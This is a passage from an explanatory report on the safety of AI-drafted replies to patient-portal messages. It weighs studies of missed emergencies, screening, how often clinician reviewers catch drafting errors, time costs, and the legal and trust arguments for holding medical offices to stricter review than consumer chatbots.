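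Extra clinical data can mislead a model. In the ChatGPT Health test, adding lab results and vital signs raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, largely because the chatbot stopped sending people with minor illnesses to the doctor. But it missed 18 of 32 emergencies with the added data and 15 of 32 without it. That difference could be chance, but the chatbot had lab results in all five cases of diabetic ketoacidosis that it missed, and in one it called the patient's normal potassium and creatinine "reassuring".

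The effect was stronger for a 27-year-old who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only his symptoms. It appeared in none when they added normal blood test results, although blood tests have no bearing on whether someone is about to take an overdose. A hospital chatbot with access to the patient's chart would process many such results.

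### Whether medical training solves it

Another possible remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a general model further on medical text. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared three medical models with three general ones on 200 real questions from users of K Health, the company that makes PatientGPT. Three other AI models scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how much harm its wording could do if the patient acted on it.

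All six models had similar averages, between 1.24 and 1.43, but the mix of risks differed. Two of the medical models gave less advice about high-alert medicines, such as insulin and blood thinners, than their general counterparts, but made more claims without a qualifier such as "may" or "could". The third gave fewer doses than its counterpart and was no more overconfident. One possible explanation is that training on medical journals and textbooks makes a model sound more certain, while training on conversations with patients does not.

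All six were small models, much weaker than those that run the hospital chatbots, and no clinician had yet checked the scores. The scoring also ignores whether an answer is correct, so a sound instruction to stop a drug can score higher than vague reassurance. The paper is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous any particular model is, but it gives a reason not to accept "medically trained" as proof of safety. The NHS study gives another reason. In that study, a medical version of Google's Gemma model did slightly better than the ordinary version, and both did far worse than OpenAI's larger general model.

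### Screening messages before they go out

If every model will give some unsafe answers, an office could screen the answers and hold back the unsafe ones. *Language-Level Safety Risk in AI-Generated Patient-Facing Messages* (Tallman, 2026) tried out a screening checklist. GPT-4 wrote 200 simulated patient-portal messages, and a psychiatric nurse practitioner checked them for diagnoses that only a clinician should make, false certainty, invented details such as nonexistent guidelines, and bias or dismissiveness.

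The preprint's abstract gives two conflicting sets of results. It reports that 102 messages (51%) had at least one fault and 80 (40%) were high-severity. By the study's own definition, a high-severity message should be blocked or rewritten, not sent as it is. Yet the nurse practitioner blocked only 20 messages, required a rewrite of 20 and referred 11 to a clinician. The other 149 (74.5%) could be sent. If all these numbers are right, those 149 included at least 29 high-severity messages.

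A counting error seems more likely. The 51 messages held back are exactly half of 102, and the 40 blocked or rewritten are exactly half of 80. The abstract also mentions 126 individual flags, exactly twice the 63 in its four categories combined. If the analysis counted everything twice, 51 messages (25.5%) had a fault, 40 (20%) were of high severity, and the contradiction disappears. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it is a good reason not to cite the 40% as it stands. Even the corrected figure would rest on one person's judgement of messages from an old model.

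The study can't show how well automated screening works, because a human did the screening. Agreement among Doshi's three AI judges is better evidence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.71 on the danger of doses and 0.66 on advice about urgency, but only 0.31 on overconfidence and 0.19 on high-alert medicines. Overconfidence was also the fault that Tallman's reviewer found most often, so AI judges may be less reliable on a very common problem.

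Agreement is also weak evidence of safety, since three judges can agree and all be wrong. Doshi's judges checked for risky wording, so an answer that didn't mention when to seek care would score zero for urgency, the same as a harmless one. Yet most of the few GPT-4 drafts that the Boston oncologists considered harmful got the urgency wrong or failed to convey it. A screen could instead check each answer against a list of what it should contain, but someone would have to write that list for every kind of complaint.

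An office also can't rely on the model's stated confidence to decide which cases a human should review. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers had chatbots rate their confidence in each decision. About 96% of the 1,665 ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots missed, so sending only low-confidence cases to a human would have caught none of the 23.

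### What newer models have changed

The rates for GPT-4 in 2023 and for the four chatbots of late 2024 were measured on products that patients would no longer get, so they are not reliable estimates for a system that an office installs now. More recent models still make the same kinds of mistakes, though it is hard to say how much less often.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on patients' questions about breathing problems, collecting 150 responses from each. In 50 responses each to high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 times (8%), Gemini 8 times (16%) and Grok 11 times (22%). The difference between this 8% and the earlier 52% for OpenAI doesn't establish an improvement, because the cases were different. On the same four emergency descriptions in their basic versions,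 ChatGPT Health missed one of four and the six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested missed 8 of 48, but four cases are too few to establish a trend.

*AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it put older and newer models through the same test. Each model interviewed simulated patients, which the researchers built from the records of 437 real intensive care patients, and then made a diagnosis. An AI evaluator scored the consultations out of 5. The diagnosis scores of OpenAI's models rose from 2.69 for GPT-4o to 3.37 for GPT-5 and 3.55 for GPT-5.5. Their scores for gathering relevant information rose from 2.71 to 2.89, then fell to 2.48. GPT-5.5 scored 4.99 for how well it phrased its questions, but in about 93% of cases it left out the patient's past medical history.

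That gap would matter less in a portal, where the software can read the patient's history. The record is less help with another weakness. When a simulated patient gave an uncertain answer, nearly all the models failed to follow it up more than 90% of the time. If the man on the new blood-pressure tablet were asked whether he had fallen and replied "not really", a nurse would want to know what he meant. The limit on the number of questions may have reduced follow-up, and very sick hospital patients are not typical of people who write to their doctor. Even so, the results suggest that newer models still fail to ask, as the chatbots of 2024 did in the study by Draelos and colleagues.

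### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the variation in reported rates comes from the choice of cases. A study of whether a chatbot recognises emergencies has to include many of them, but most messages to a doctor's office are not emergencies. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one message in 200 describes an emergency and that the AI misses half of these but makes no other errors. The same software would then have a failure rate of 50% in a study of emergencies alone and 0.25% in a study of all messages. Even at the lower rate, a health system that receives 5 million messages a year would have 12,500 missed emergencies.

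The choice of cases can also make a model look better than it is. Six models reached an overall accuracy of 89% in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half of the 50 cases needed the emergency department immediately, so a program that sent every patient there would have scored 50%.

The rate depends just as much on how a study defines "unsafe". In the study of breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its responses, but severely in only 1.3%. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports a wider range of figures, which could support arguments for or against unreviewed messages. ChatGPT severely under-triaged in 2.2% of responses, made a major safety error in 5.6% and under-triaged in 10%. It failed to give a complete response to a crisis in 18 of 30 cases (60%).

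Studies of actual patients found lower rates, though the technology was not quite the same. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%. The lowest rate came from a study that seems to have counted only under-triage likely to cause harm. No study attributed a serious adverse event to the AI. This is somewhat reassuring, but several of the studies covered only a few hundred cases, and at least one of the tools dates from the COVID-19 surge, before medical offices began using generative AI.

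The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison with humans. A 5% rate of unsafe answers from AI would be a strong argument for review if clinicians answering the same messages gave unsafe advice 1% of the time, but an argument for letting the AI answer if they did so 10% of the time. Draelos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the rate for physicians. They guess that it is far below 5%, because a physician knows the patient and can see the chart. Clinicians' answers also vary. When the oncologists in Boston wrote their own replies to the simulated patients, Chen and colleagues found that the oncologists agreed on the clinical content only slightly more than expected by chance.

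*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* is one of the few studies that compared AI with humans. Nurses assigned the same urgency as a physician to 53.1% of about 1,500 children in an emergency department. ChatGPT 4o, an older model, matched the physician for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. But the study treated the physician's decision as correct, so it couldn't detect the physician's mistakes.

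For patient messages, a fair test would give the AI and the office's clinicians the same messages and charts, and have other clinicians judge the replies without knowing who wrote them. It would also have to record what happened to patients while they waited for a reply. If a patient who wrote in about dizziness faints on Sunday because nobody has answered him, that harm should count against the clinicians, even if the reply they send on Monday is faultless.

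## Does clinician review catch the errors, and what does it cost?

Review prevents errors only if the reviewer notices them. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) tested whether doctors do. Twenty practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained a significant error.

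### The four faulty drafts

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, one of the emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed.

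In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians each missed, on average, about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to correct each error. They did worst on the ketoacidosis draft, which only five flagged.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and still left the mistake in. An office that used edits as evidence of careful review would have counted those four as successes.

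Even so, in a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use.

The study was a small simulation. The physicians had no real patient with years of notes behind the message, and they knew nobody would get hurt. Real reviewers might be more careful for those reasons, or less careful at the end of a long clinic. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing from scratch. Four errors are also too few to show which kinds physicians tend to catch.

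### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which traced the bias to limited attention. People are most likely to skip their own check when other tasks demand their attention. The 2026 paper adds that fluent explanations make a language model's answers seem more credible. Both problems affect a busy doctor reviewing a well-written draft.

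Reliable software can make the bias worse. Biro and colleagues suggest that the sound drafts in their test may have made the physicians less vigilant. More than a fifth of the test's drafts were faulty. If only one in 100 were, a reviewer would typically read dozens of good drafts before a bad one came up, and she would probably be less alert when it did. A better model would still send fewer errors to patients, but reviewers might catch a smaller share of its errors.

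A related problem is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. A clinician who has just read a sensible paragraph about stomach viruses can easily attribute a sick child's symptoms to one.

The Boston experiment with simulated cancer patients shows how strongly a draft can influence the doctor who edits it. Chen and colleagues had six oncologists answer patients' questions themselves and later edit GPT-4's answers to the same questions. The edited replies averaged 160 words, nearly as long as the drafts and almost five times as long as the doctors' own replies. Their content was also much closer to the drafts than to what the doctors had written themselves. Agreement between doctors who answered the same patient rose from 0.10, barely above chance, to 0.52 when they edited drafts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

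Some of this may be improvement, since more consistent advice is good if it is right. But Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment of the patient when they were supposed to use the model to express their own.

### How many errors might get through

Suppose 71 of 1,000 drafts contain an error that could cause severe harm, the rate at which the Boston oncologists flagged GPT-4's drafts. If reviewers miss the error in 65% to 75% of those drafts, as in the test by Biro and colleagues, about 46 to 53 would still reach patients, and review would stop the other 18 to 25.

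This is an illustration, not an estimate, because it combines figures from two very different studies. The figure of 71 comes from doctors' assessments of an old model's answers to fictional cancer patients. The miss rate comes from four errors in primary care, one of them a typo. Reviewers may find dangerous advice easier or harder to spot than those errors.

The illustration also assumes that clinicians use every draft, but in the Stanford pilot they started from the draft only about 20% of the time. If they picked drafts at random at that rate, they would base replies on about 14 of the 71 dangerous drafts and fail to catch 9 to 11 of them. Clinicians probably pick the better drafts, so the number might be even lower, although a draft that a doctor rejects can still influence what she writes instead.

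If an office stops reviewing drafts, its clinicians can no longer correct a draft before it goes out, or ignore it and answer the patient themselves. Ignoring drafts may prevent more errors than editing them does. If the software sent all 1,000 drafts directly, patients would receive all 71 dangerous ones.

### Do clinicians make AI's answers better or worse?

Several recent trials have tested doctors working with AI, though on written cases rather than patient messages. Most found that AI improved the doctors' answers, but it is less clear whether the doctors' input improved the AI's answers.

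*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of the randomised trials. In the trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), physicians with access to GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care than physicians without it, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), the AI gave either the first or the second opinion on a case. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but physicians with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

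In a larger and more recent trial, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, expanded in 2026), 101 American physicians each wrote management plans for six cases based on real questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. They could not use AI for two of the cases, could consult GPT-5.4 for two, and could use any resource for the other two. Access to AI improved their plans, but they frequently left out good recommendations that the AI had made, and they scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had included those recommendations, the combined plans would have beaten both the physicians' and the AI's. The physicians hardly questioned the AI, exchanging fewer than two messages with it per case on average.

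Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in the AI systems' own answers. A reviewer can create the same kind of error by deleting a sentence about when to go to hospital because the message seems too long.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the published counts imply that the AI was right on 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher if they had always copied its answer.

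In the same counts, the physicians reached the right answer on 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, and a wrong answer on 67 of the 644 where it was right. As reviewers of the AI's answers, they therefore added more than twice as many errors as they removed. They corrected about a third of the AI's errors, close to the share of faulty drafts that physicians in the simulated inbox corrected.

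Reviewers may still make an office safer. Exam questions suit AI because everything needed to answer them is on the page. In an office, a nurse can check last year's notes or phone the patient, and she may remember that he tends to play down his symptoms. An accuracy score also counts all mistakes equally. A reviewer who introduces five harmless errors and stops one fatal one lowers the score but does more good than harm. These trials can't show how often that happens, but they do show that one can't assume a doctor plus an AI is safer than either alone.

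### What review costs in clinicians' time

Evidence is mixed at best on whether editing an AI draft is quicker than writing a reply, as clinicians and their employers had hoped. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In real inboxes, clinicians rarely started from the drafts and almost always had to edit those they used. Many felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

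An earlier review by many of the same researchers, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), reports usage of AI drafts ranging from 12% at one organisation to 35.8% at another after nurses joined the trial. At the second organisation, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

Reviewing AI drafts mostly adds reading time. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians at UC San Diego who had the drafts with colleagues who didn't yet have them. Those with drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages.

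*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) found much the same trade-off in 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, but kept a meaningful part of its text in only about a quarter of all replies. When they kept that much, they typically read for 53 seconds before starting and wrote for 74, compared with 34 and 88 seconds when they started from a blank reply. The typical total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

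Across more than 55,000 messages, New York University researchers found that clinicians who used an AI draft replied only about 7%, or 20 seconds, faster, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Clinicians may have used drafts mainly for easy messages, which would explain some of the difference. They ignored about four in five drafts, which appeared on screen whether they wanted them or not. The researchers estimated that reading a draft as well as the patient's message more than doubles the reading time.

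A tool can still be worth having if it makes the work less tiring. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues found that clinicians' average mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100. However, fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys, and the pilot had no comparison group.

### Dartmouth's analysis

Doctors could plausibly spend longer fixing an AI draft than writing a reply themselves. The Dartmouth study is often cited for this claim, and in Dartmouth's announcement the computer scientist Sarah Preum warns against making doctors into an "AI janitor". But the researchers did not time any clinicians, and their models never drafted replies for live use.

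Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing AI-drafted replies to patients would need. They collected 146,000 past exchanges between patients and clinicians, set aside about 144,000 for training models, and drew test sets of 100 to 300 messages each from the rest. Another AI model then compared each draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into that reply.

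The best commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro when given instructions on what a good reply contains. Its drafts included 43% of what the clinicians had said, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. The researchers estimated that the best models would reduce editing by about a quarter. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts won't help much until clinicians have to edit less than 30% of them. Even the best models are far from that threshold.

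But an AI draft can differ from a clinician's reply without being wrong. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it reduced editing by only 24%, slightly less than the best AI drafts did. Clinicians disagree about what to tell patients, so some of their edits to AI drafts may reflect personal preference rather than errors in the drafts.

A more serious difference seems to be that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for the clinicians. In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply about changes to her diet that the medicine might require, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

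To fix a draft like that, a reviewer has to think through the patient's case from the beginning, because checking each sentence isn't enough. The draft therefore saves her very little work.

### What the review requirement itself costs

All these studies test whether drafts help clinicians who have to answer the message anyway, but an organisation thinking of dropping review wants to know how much clinician time it would save if the AI answered alone. It could save nearly all of it. BJC HealthCare and WashU would need about 5 million replies a year if every portal message got one. At the Dutch hospital's 153 seconds per reply, those would take more than 210,000 hours, the working year of over 100 full-time clinicians. Some of the saving would disappear if patients called to ask what the AI had meant, or came in sicker because it was wrong.

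Clinician review makes patients wait. Guo and colleagues found that patients complain of slow replies and of trouble reaching the right person, while physicians who get many requests for medical advice do more work after hours. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite earlier findings that over a third of clinicians' inbox time falls outside working hours. To review night-time messages at night, an organisation would have to ask clinicians to work more after hours or hire people to do it.

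Whether a wait is dangerous depends on the message. A weekend's delay may only worry the man with the dizziness if he just needs to stand up more slowly, but he could break a hip if he is about to faint on the stairs. Wu and colleagues also scored the harm from doing nothing, which helps compare the risk of delay with the risk of bad advice. Inaction could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, while following the AI systems' advice could have done so in 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the system. The 37% is surely far too high for portal messages, since a doctor had already asked a specialist for help in these cases, and waiting until Monday is not the same as never acting. But even a much lower figure would be a real drawback of review.

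The child with ketoacidosis would be in danger with or without clinician review. An instant reply about stomach viruses could persuade the parents to stay at home, but if the draft waited until Monday for a doctor to correct it, the child could by then be in intensive care or dead. Such a family needs a correct answer within minutes. An office can meet part of this need without generative AI by automatically sending a clinician's prewritten warning that lists the symptoms that need emergency care. It can also pay a nurse to read messages at night.

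People without a doctor have no clinician of their own to review an AI's draft. Mass General Brigham's remote physicians show that a review requirement doesn't have to exclude these people, but a program with such a requirement can serve only as many of them as its clinicians have time for. Those it turns away may well ask a consumer chatbot, whose answers no clinician reviews.

### Is weak review worse than none?

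If reviewers miss most errors, review arguably does harm by making others less careful. A patient who reads that a named doctor "reviewed and edited" a message has little reason to question it. A hospital may test its software less thoroughly if it believes doctors will catch the mistakes.

Doctors seem to trust clinician review strongly. *When AI Writes Back* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 physicians who had used AI drafts at an academic health centre. Most had no ethical objection to the drafts as long as a physician reviewed them and had the final say. One compared this to signing off on a reply by a nurse or a trainee. Another worried that overworked medical assistants "may just point and click." This worry is realistic, since the NYU researchers observed that AI drafts let organisations pass more messages to support staff. A medical assistant's approval is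 not equivalent to a licensed clinician's review, even if the patient sees the same notice at the bottom of the message.

This is a good argument against telling patients that a doctor has checked a message she has barely looked at, but a weaker one for dropping the check. In the 1,000-draft illustration, removing review would raise the number of severe errors that reach patients from between 46 and 53 to 71, an increase of a third to a half. For weak review to be worse than none, false comfort and reviewers' own mistakes would have to cause at least 18 to 25 severe errors per 1,000 drafts. That is possible, given how often the physicians in the skin disease study rejected correct answers, but that much damage from editing messages would be surprising. An office could also reduce the false comfort by telling patients honestly what its reviewers do.

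### How to make review work better

The simplest improvement is a minimum reading time. Ochsner Health already times its reviewers, and software could also disable the send button until the reviewer has had time to read the draft. A draft of average length in the Boston experiment would take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. This would stop reviewers from sending drafts too quickly to have read them, but it wouldn't have helped the physicians who read the faulty drafts closely enough to edit them and still missed the error.

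Test errors would address inattention more directly. An office could occasionally put a draft with a known mistake in a clinician's queue and automatically block it if she tried to send it. Airport security tests X-ray screeners the same way, with false images of weapons. If one draft in 100 were a test, a clinician who answers 20 messages a day would get about one a week, which would give her a reason to keep looking for errors. An office with 100 clinicians would collect about 100 results a week, enough to tell whether its reviewers catch a third of errors or nine-tenths. The tests would have to include missing warnings and overlooked emergencies as well as wrong doses, because practising only on typos would mainly teach reviewers to find typos.

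A system could also highlight the uncertain parts of a draft or show the evidence for them, but this can backfire. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases in which a physician had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the errors that seemed supported may have been more convincing anyway. But *AI Consilium* also cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. A model's confidence is no better as a guide, since chatbots in an earlier test were highly confident about every emergency they missed.

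It may be more useful to show the reviewer what is missing. For the dizzy man, the software could flag that the chart contains no standing blood pressure and that nobody has asked whether he fell. Seegmiller and colleagues similarly suggest giving clinicians short prompts about what to cover instead of finished text. A prompt to ask about pregnancy would have helped more with the nauseated woman than a paragraph about diet, and it would not have given the clinician a finished answer to anchor on.

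An office could also ask for the clinician's judgement before it shows her the draft. She might read the patient's message and choose between "emergency", "visit this week" and "no visit needed", and the software would alert her if the draft implied something different. This takes a few seconds and focuses on urgency, where the most harmful drafts tend to go wrong. She might still defer to a wrong draft. The physicians in the skin disease study also committed to an answer first, and when they were right and the AI was wrong, they still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers.

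Finally, an office could save its clinicians' attention for the messages that need it. The NYU researchers propose that AI draft replies only to the kinds of messages for which clinicians tend to use the drafts. Clinicians would then read fewer useless drafts and write the difficult replies without a draft influencing them. A bolder version would let the AI answer low-risk messages by itself and have clinicians review only the risky ones. Both versions depend on sorting the messages correctly, and the sorting can fail for the same reason as the draft. Software that mistakes a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach virus is likely to classify the message as low-risk too, and under the bolder version its reply would go to the parents without review.

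## Why hold a medical office to a stricter rule than a consumer chatbot?

No clinician reads ChatGPT's answers before users see them. If the man who gets dizzy on his new tablet types his question into ChatGPT on Friday night, he has a reply within seconds. A rule that makes his doctor's office hold back much the same words until a nurse has read them needs a justification, particularly as reviewers miss so many errors. The argument for the rule goes roughly like this:

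1. Patients act on a message from the office because it carries their doctor's authority.
2. The office owes its patients a duty of care, which the maker of a consumer chatbot disclaims.
3. A clinician knows things about the patient that the record omits.
4. One faulty system repeats its error across thousands of patients.
5. When advice harms a patient, someone identifiable must answer for it.
6. A licensed clinician should therefore read each recommendation before the patient receives it.

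Someone could accept every premise and still reject the conclusion, because better testing, honest labels or good insurance might address the same problems. Each premise has to be true and also give a reason to choose clinician review over those alternatives.

### The two settings side by side

| | The office's own tool | A consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | The patient writes to the people treating him, and the office decides that software will answer | The user picks the chatbot and opens it |
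| What the user expects | An answer that someone with his chart stands behind | Quick information, to trust or not |
| Access to the record | Direct, though the record has gaps | Only what the user types, uploads or connects |
| Consent | Doubtful if he doesn't know that software wrote the reply | He accepts the company's terms, often unread |
| Follow-up | Staff can call him, book a visit and correct the advice, if they can see it | None unless he seeks care himself |
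| Redress | A malpractice claim or a complaint about the clinic | A lawsuit against the maker, on theories that courts are still testing |

Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, told PBS that he sees consumer AI tools as a better way to search the web. On that view, it is unsurprising that a medical office faces a stricter rule than a chatbot, since people do not expect a doctor to approve Google's results.

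Some of the contrasts are smaller in practice. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in early 2026 and found that 41% of those who had used AI for health in the past year had given it personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes. That is 13% of all adults. So a consumer chatbot may have part of the man's record, but only the part he chose to share. Hiltzik's *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet* points out that gaps in what people upload may affect the advice they get.

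A medical office may have a weaker claim to consent than a consumer chatbot, because a person who opens ChatGPT knows he is talking to software, while a patient who writes to his doctor is asking to hear from his doctor. In Salesforce's *Patients Trust Their Doctor's AI Agents 3x More Than Public AI* (2026), a survey of 3,200 adults in eight countries, 91% said patients should have the right to opt out of AI-driven clinical recommendations. Salesforce sells AI agents to health systems, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate that number. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* reports similar wishes among 313 patients of an urban safety-net system, which serves many poor or uninsured people, with 92% emphasising transparency and 82% clinician oversight.

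### Do patients act on the doctor's authority?

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), tested whether the source of a message changes how people judge it. They showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient asked about eating eggs with high cholesterol, about chest discomfort and about freezing her eggs. For each question, the advice was the same, but they told each participant it came from either a registered nurse replying through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

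For the cholesterol and chest scenarios, participants rated the nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. They were also somewhat more likely to say that the patient should follow the nurse's advice. A clinician's name therefore adds a modest amount of weight. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much. The doctor's authority is useful when sound advice is surprising. For example, a man who feels dizzy on a medication may not believe he should keep taking it unless he trusts whoever tells him to.

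The AI nurse and ChatGPT did not differ reliably, which suggests that patients don't trust software more just because someone calls it medical. But Landrum and colleagues did not present the AI nurse as part of the patient's own clinic, and they excluded anyone who could not correctly say who had given the advice. Real patients skim, and one who misses the line about AI at the bottom of a portal message may well trust it as much as a message from a nurse.

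Surveys that ask directly about a clinic's own AI have produced conflicting results. Salesforce found that patients were three times likelier to trust an AI agent in their doctor's portal than a public chatbot. Wolters Kluwer's *Do patients trust AI in healthcare enough to use it?* found that fewer than one in four patients trusted an AI assistant, whether it came from a big technology company or from their local hospital or primary care provider. Both could be right if very few people trust a public chatbot and a somewhat larger minority trust the hospital's. Unlike these company surveys, *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) came from researchers with no product to sell. It surveyed 2,039 American adults in 2023 and found that 65.8% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust that it would make sure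 an AI tool didn't harm them.

These averages include many people who would never use such a tool. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. The patients who rely on a clinic's chatbot will presumably come mostly from the more trusting group.

Patients may also assume that their clinician has vetted any tool in the portal, as Rock Health's *Epic goes APE (Art, Penny, and Emmie)* suggests. It cites as evidence that 89% of consumers would share health data with their provider, 13% with a health technology company and 7% with a technology company. But these figures measure willingness to share data, and a patient could trust a hospital with their data without trusting its chatbot to assess their chest pain.

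People can also act on bad advice that has no doctor's name on it. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) cites an experiment by Shekar and colleagues in which lay participants could not reliably tell low-accuracy AI answers from physicians' answers and found both similarly trustworthy. It also cites a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which about a fifth had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those said they had changed their medicines because of it. A medical office's name therefore adds to the trust people already place in AI advice, but nobody has measured how much it adds for a clinic's own tool.

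### Whether a duty of care requires review

The office took this man on as a patient and prescribed the tablet that may be making him dizzy, so it owes him a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm him. If a doctor there answers him carelessly, the patient can sue for malpractice, and a court will compare the doctor's conduct with what a reasonably prudent physician would have done in the same circumstances.

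Chatbot makers try to avoid any such obligation. After a July 2026 lawsuit over medical advice, OpenAI said that under its terms of service, people should not use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, according to eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. An Anthropic spokesman told Hiltzik that the company's chatbot, Claude, frames its responses as general health information. Yet the disclaimers that users might see have all but disappeared from AI platforms, according to Stanford and Berkeley researchers whom Hiltzik cites.

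Courts may still hold the makers of consumer chatbots liable. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old chatbot user, a federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product in a claim of defective design, regardless of its terms of service. Etkin and Joralemon note that the case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review that ruling.

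The July 2026 suit, *Winters v. OpenAI*, resembles the dizzy man's case. *AI in Health Care*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, summarises the complaint. A pastor with chronic symptoms claims that ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and repeatedly assured him that his dizziness and a tender groin were not serious. He says a blood clot in his lungs then nearly killed him, and that his doctors blamed long immobility from following the chatbot's advice. These are allegations, not court findings. If suits like his succeed, the law will treat the two settings more alike, though they would still differ in that the office prescribed the tablet and invited the patient to write.

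Etkin and Joralemon argue that courts could even come to expect physicians to ask patients whether a consumer chatbot has advised them about their medicines.

However, an office may be able to meet a duty of reasonable care in more than one way. In principle, it could show that its system answers patients as safely as its nurses do. That would be hard to show today without a good comparison of AI and clinicians on the same messages. The duty is therefore a reason to keep clinician review until an office can show this.

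### What the chart leaves out

Charts do have large gaps. Etkin and Joralemon cite a review of earlier studies in which patients told their clinicians about herbal and similar remedies only about a third of the time, often because the clinicians didn't ask. A routine medication check can also miss that a patient has stopped taking a drug because a chatbot told him to. If the dizzy man skipped his tablets on Thursday on ChatGPT's advice, his record would still list them as current.

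But the nurse who reviews the draft on Monday may not know this either. She has the same chart as the software, so if the man has told nobody, she won't learn it from the draft. In a large organisation, she may never have met him.

Clinicians don't always use what they know about a patient. Wendy Goldberg, a 79-year-old retired lawyer in Los Angeles, asked her primary care provider how much protein she should eat to help her bones. The reply told her to stop smoking, avoid alcohol, exercise regularly and eat "adequate protein", although she didn't smoke or drink and worked out three times a week. Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* (2026) reports that she then asked ChatGPT, which answered within seconds.

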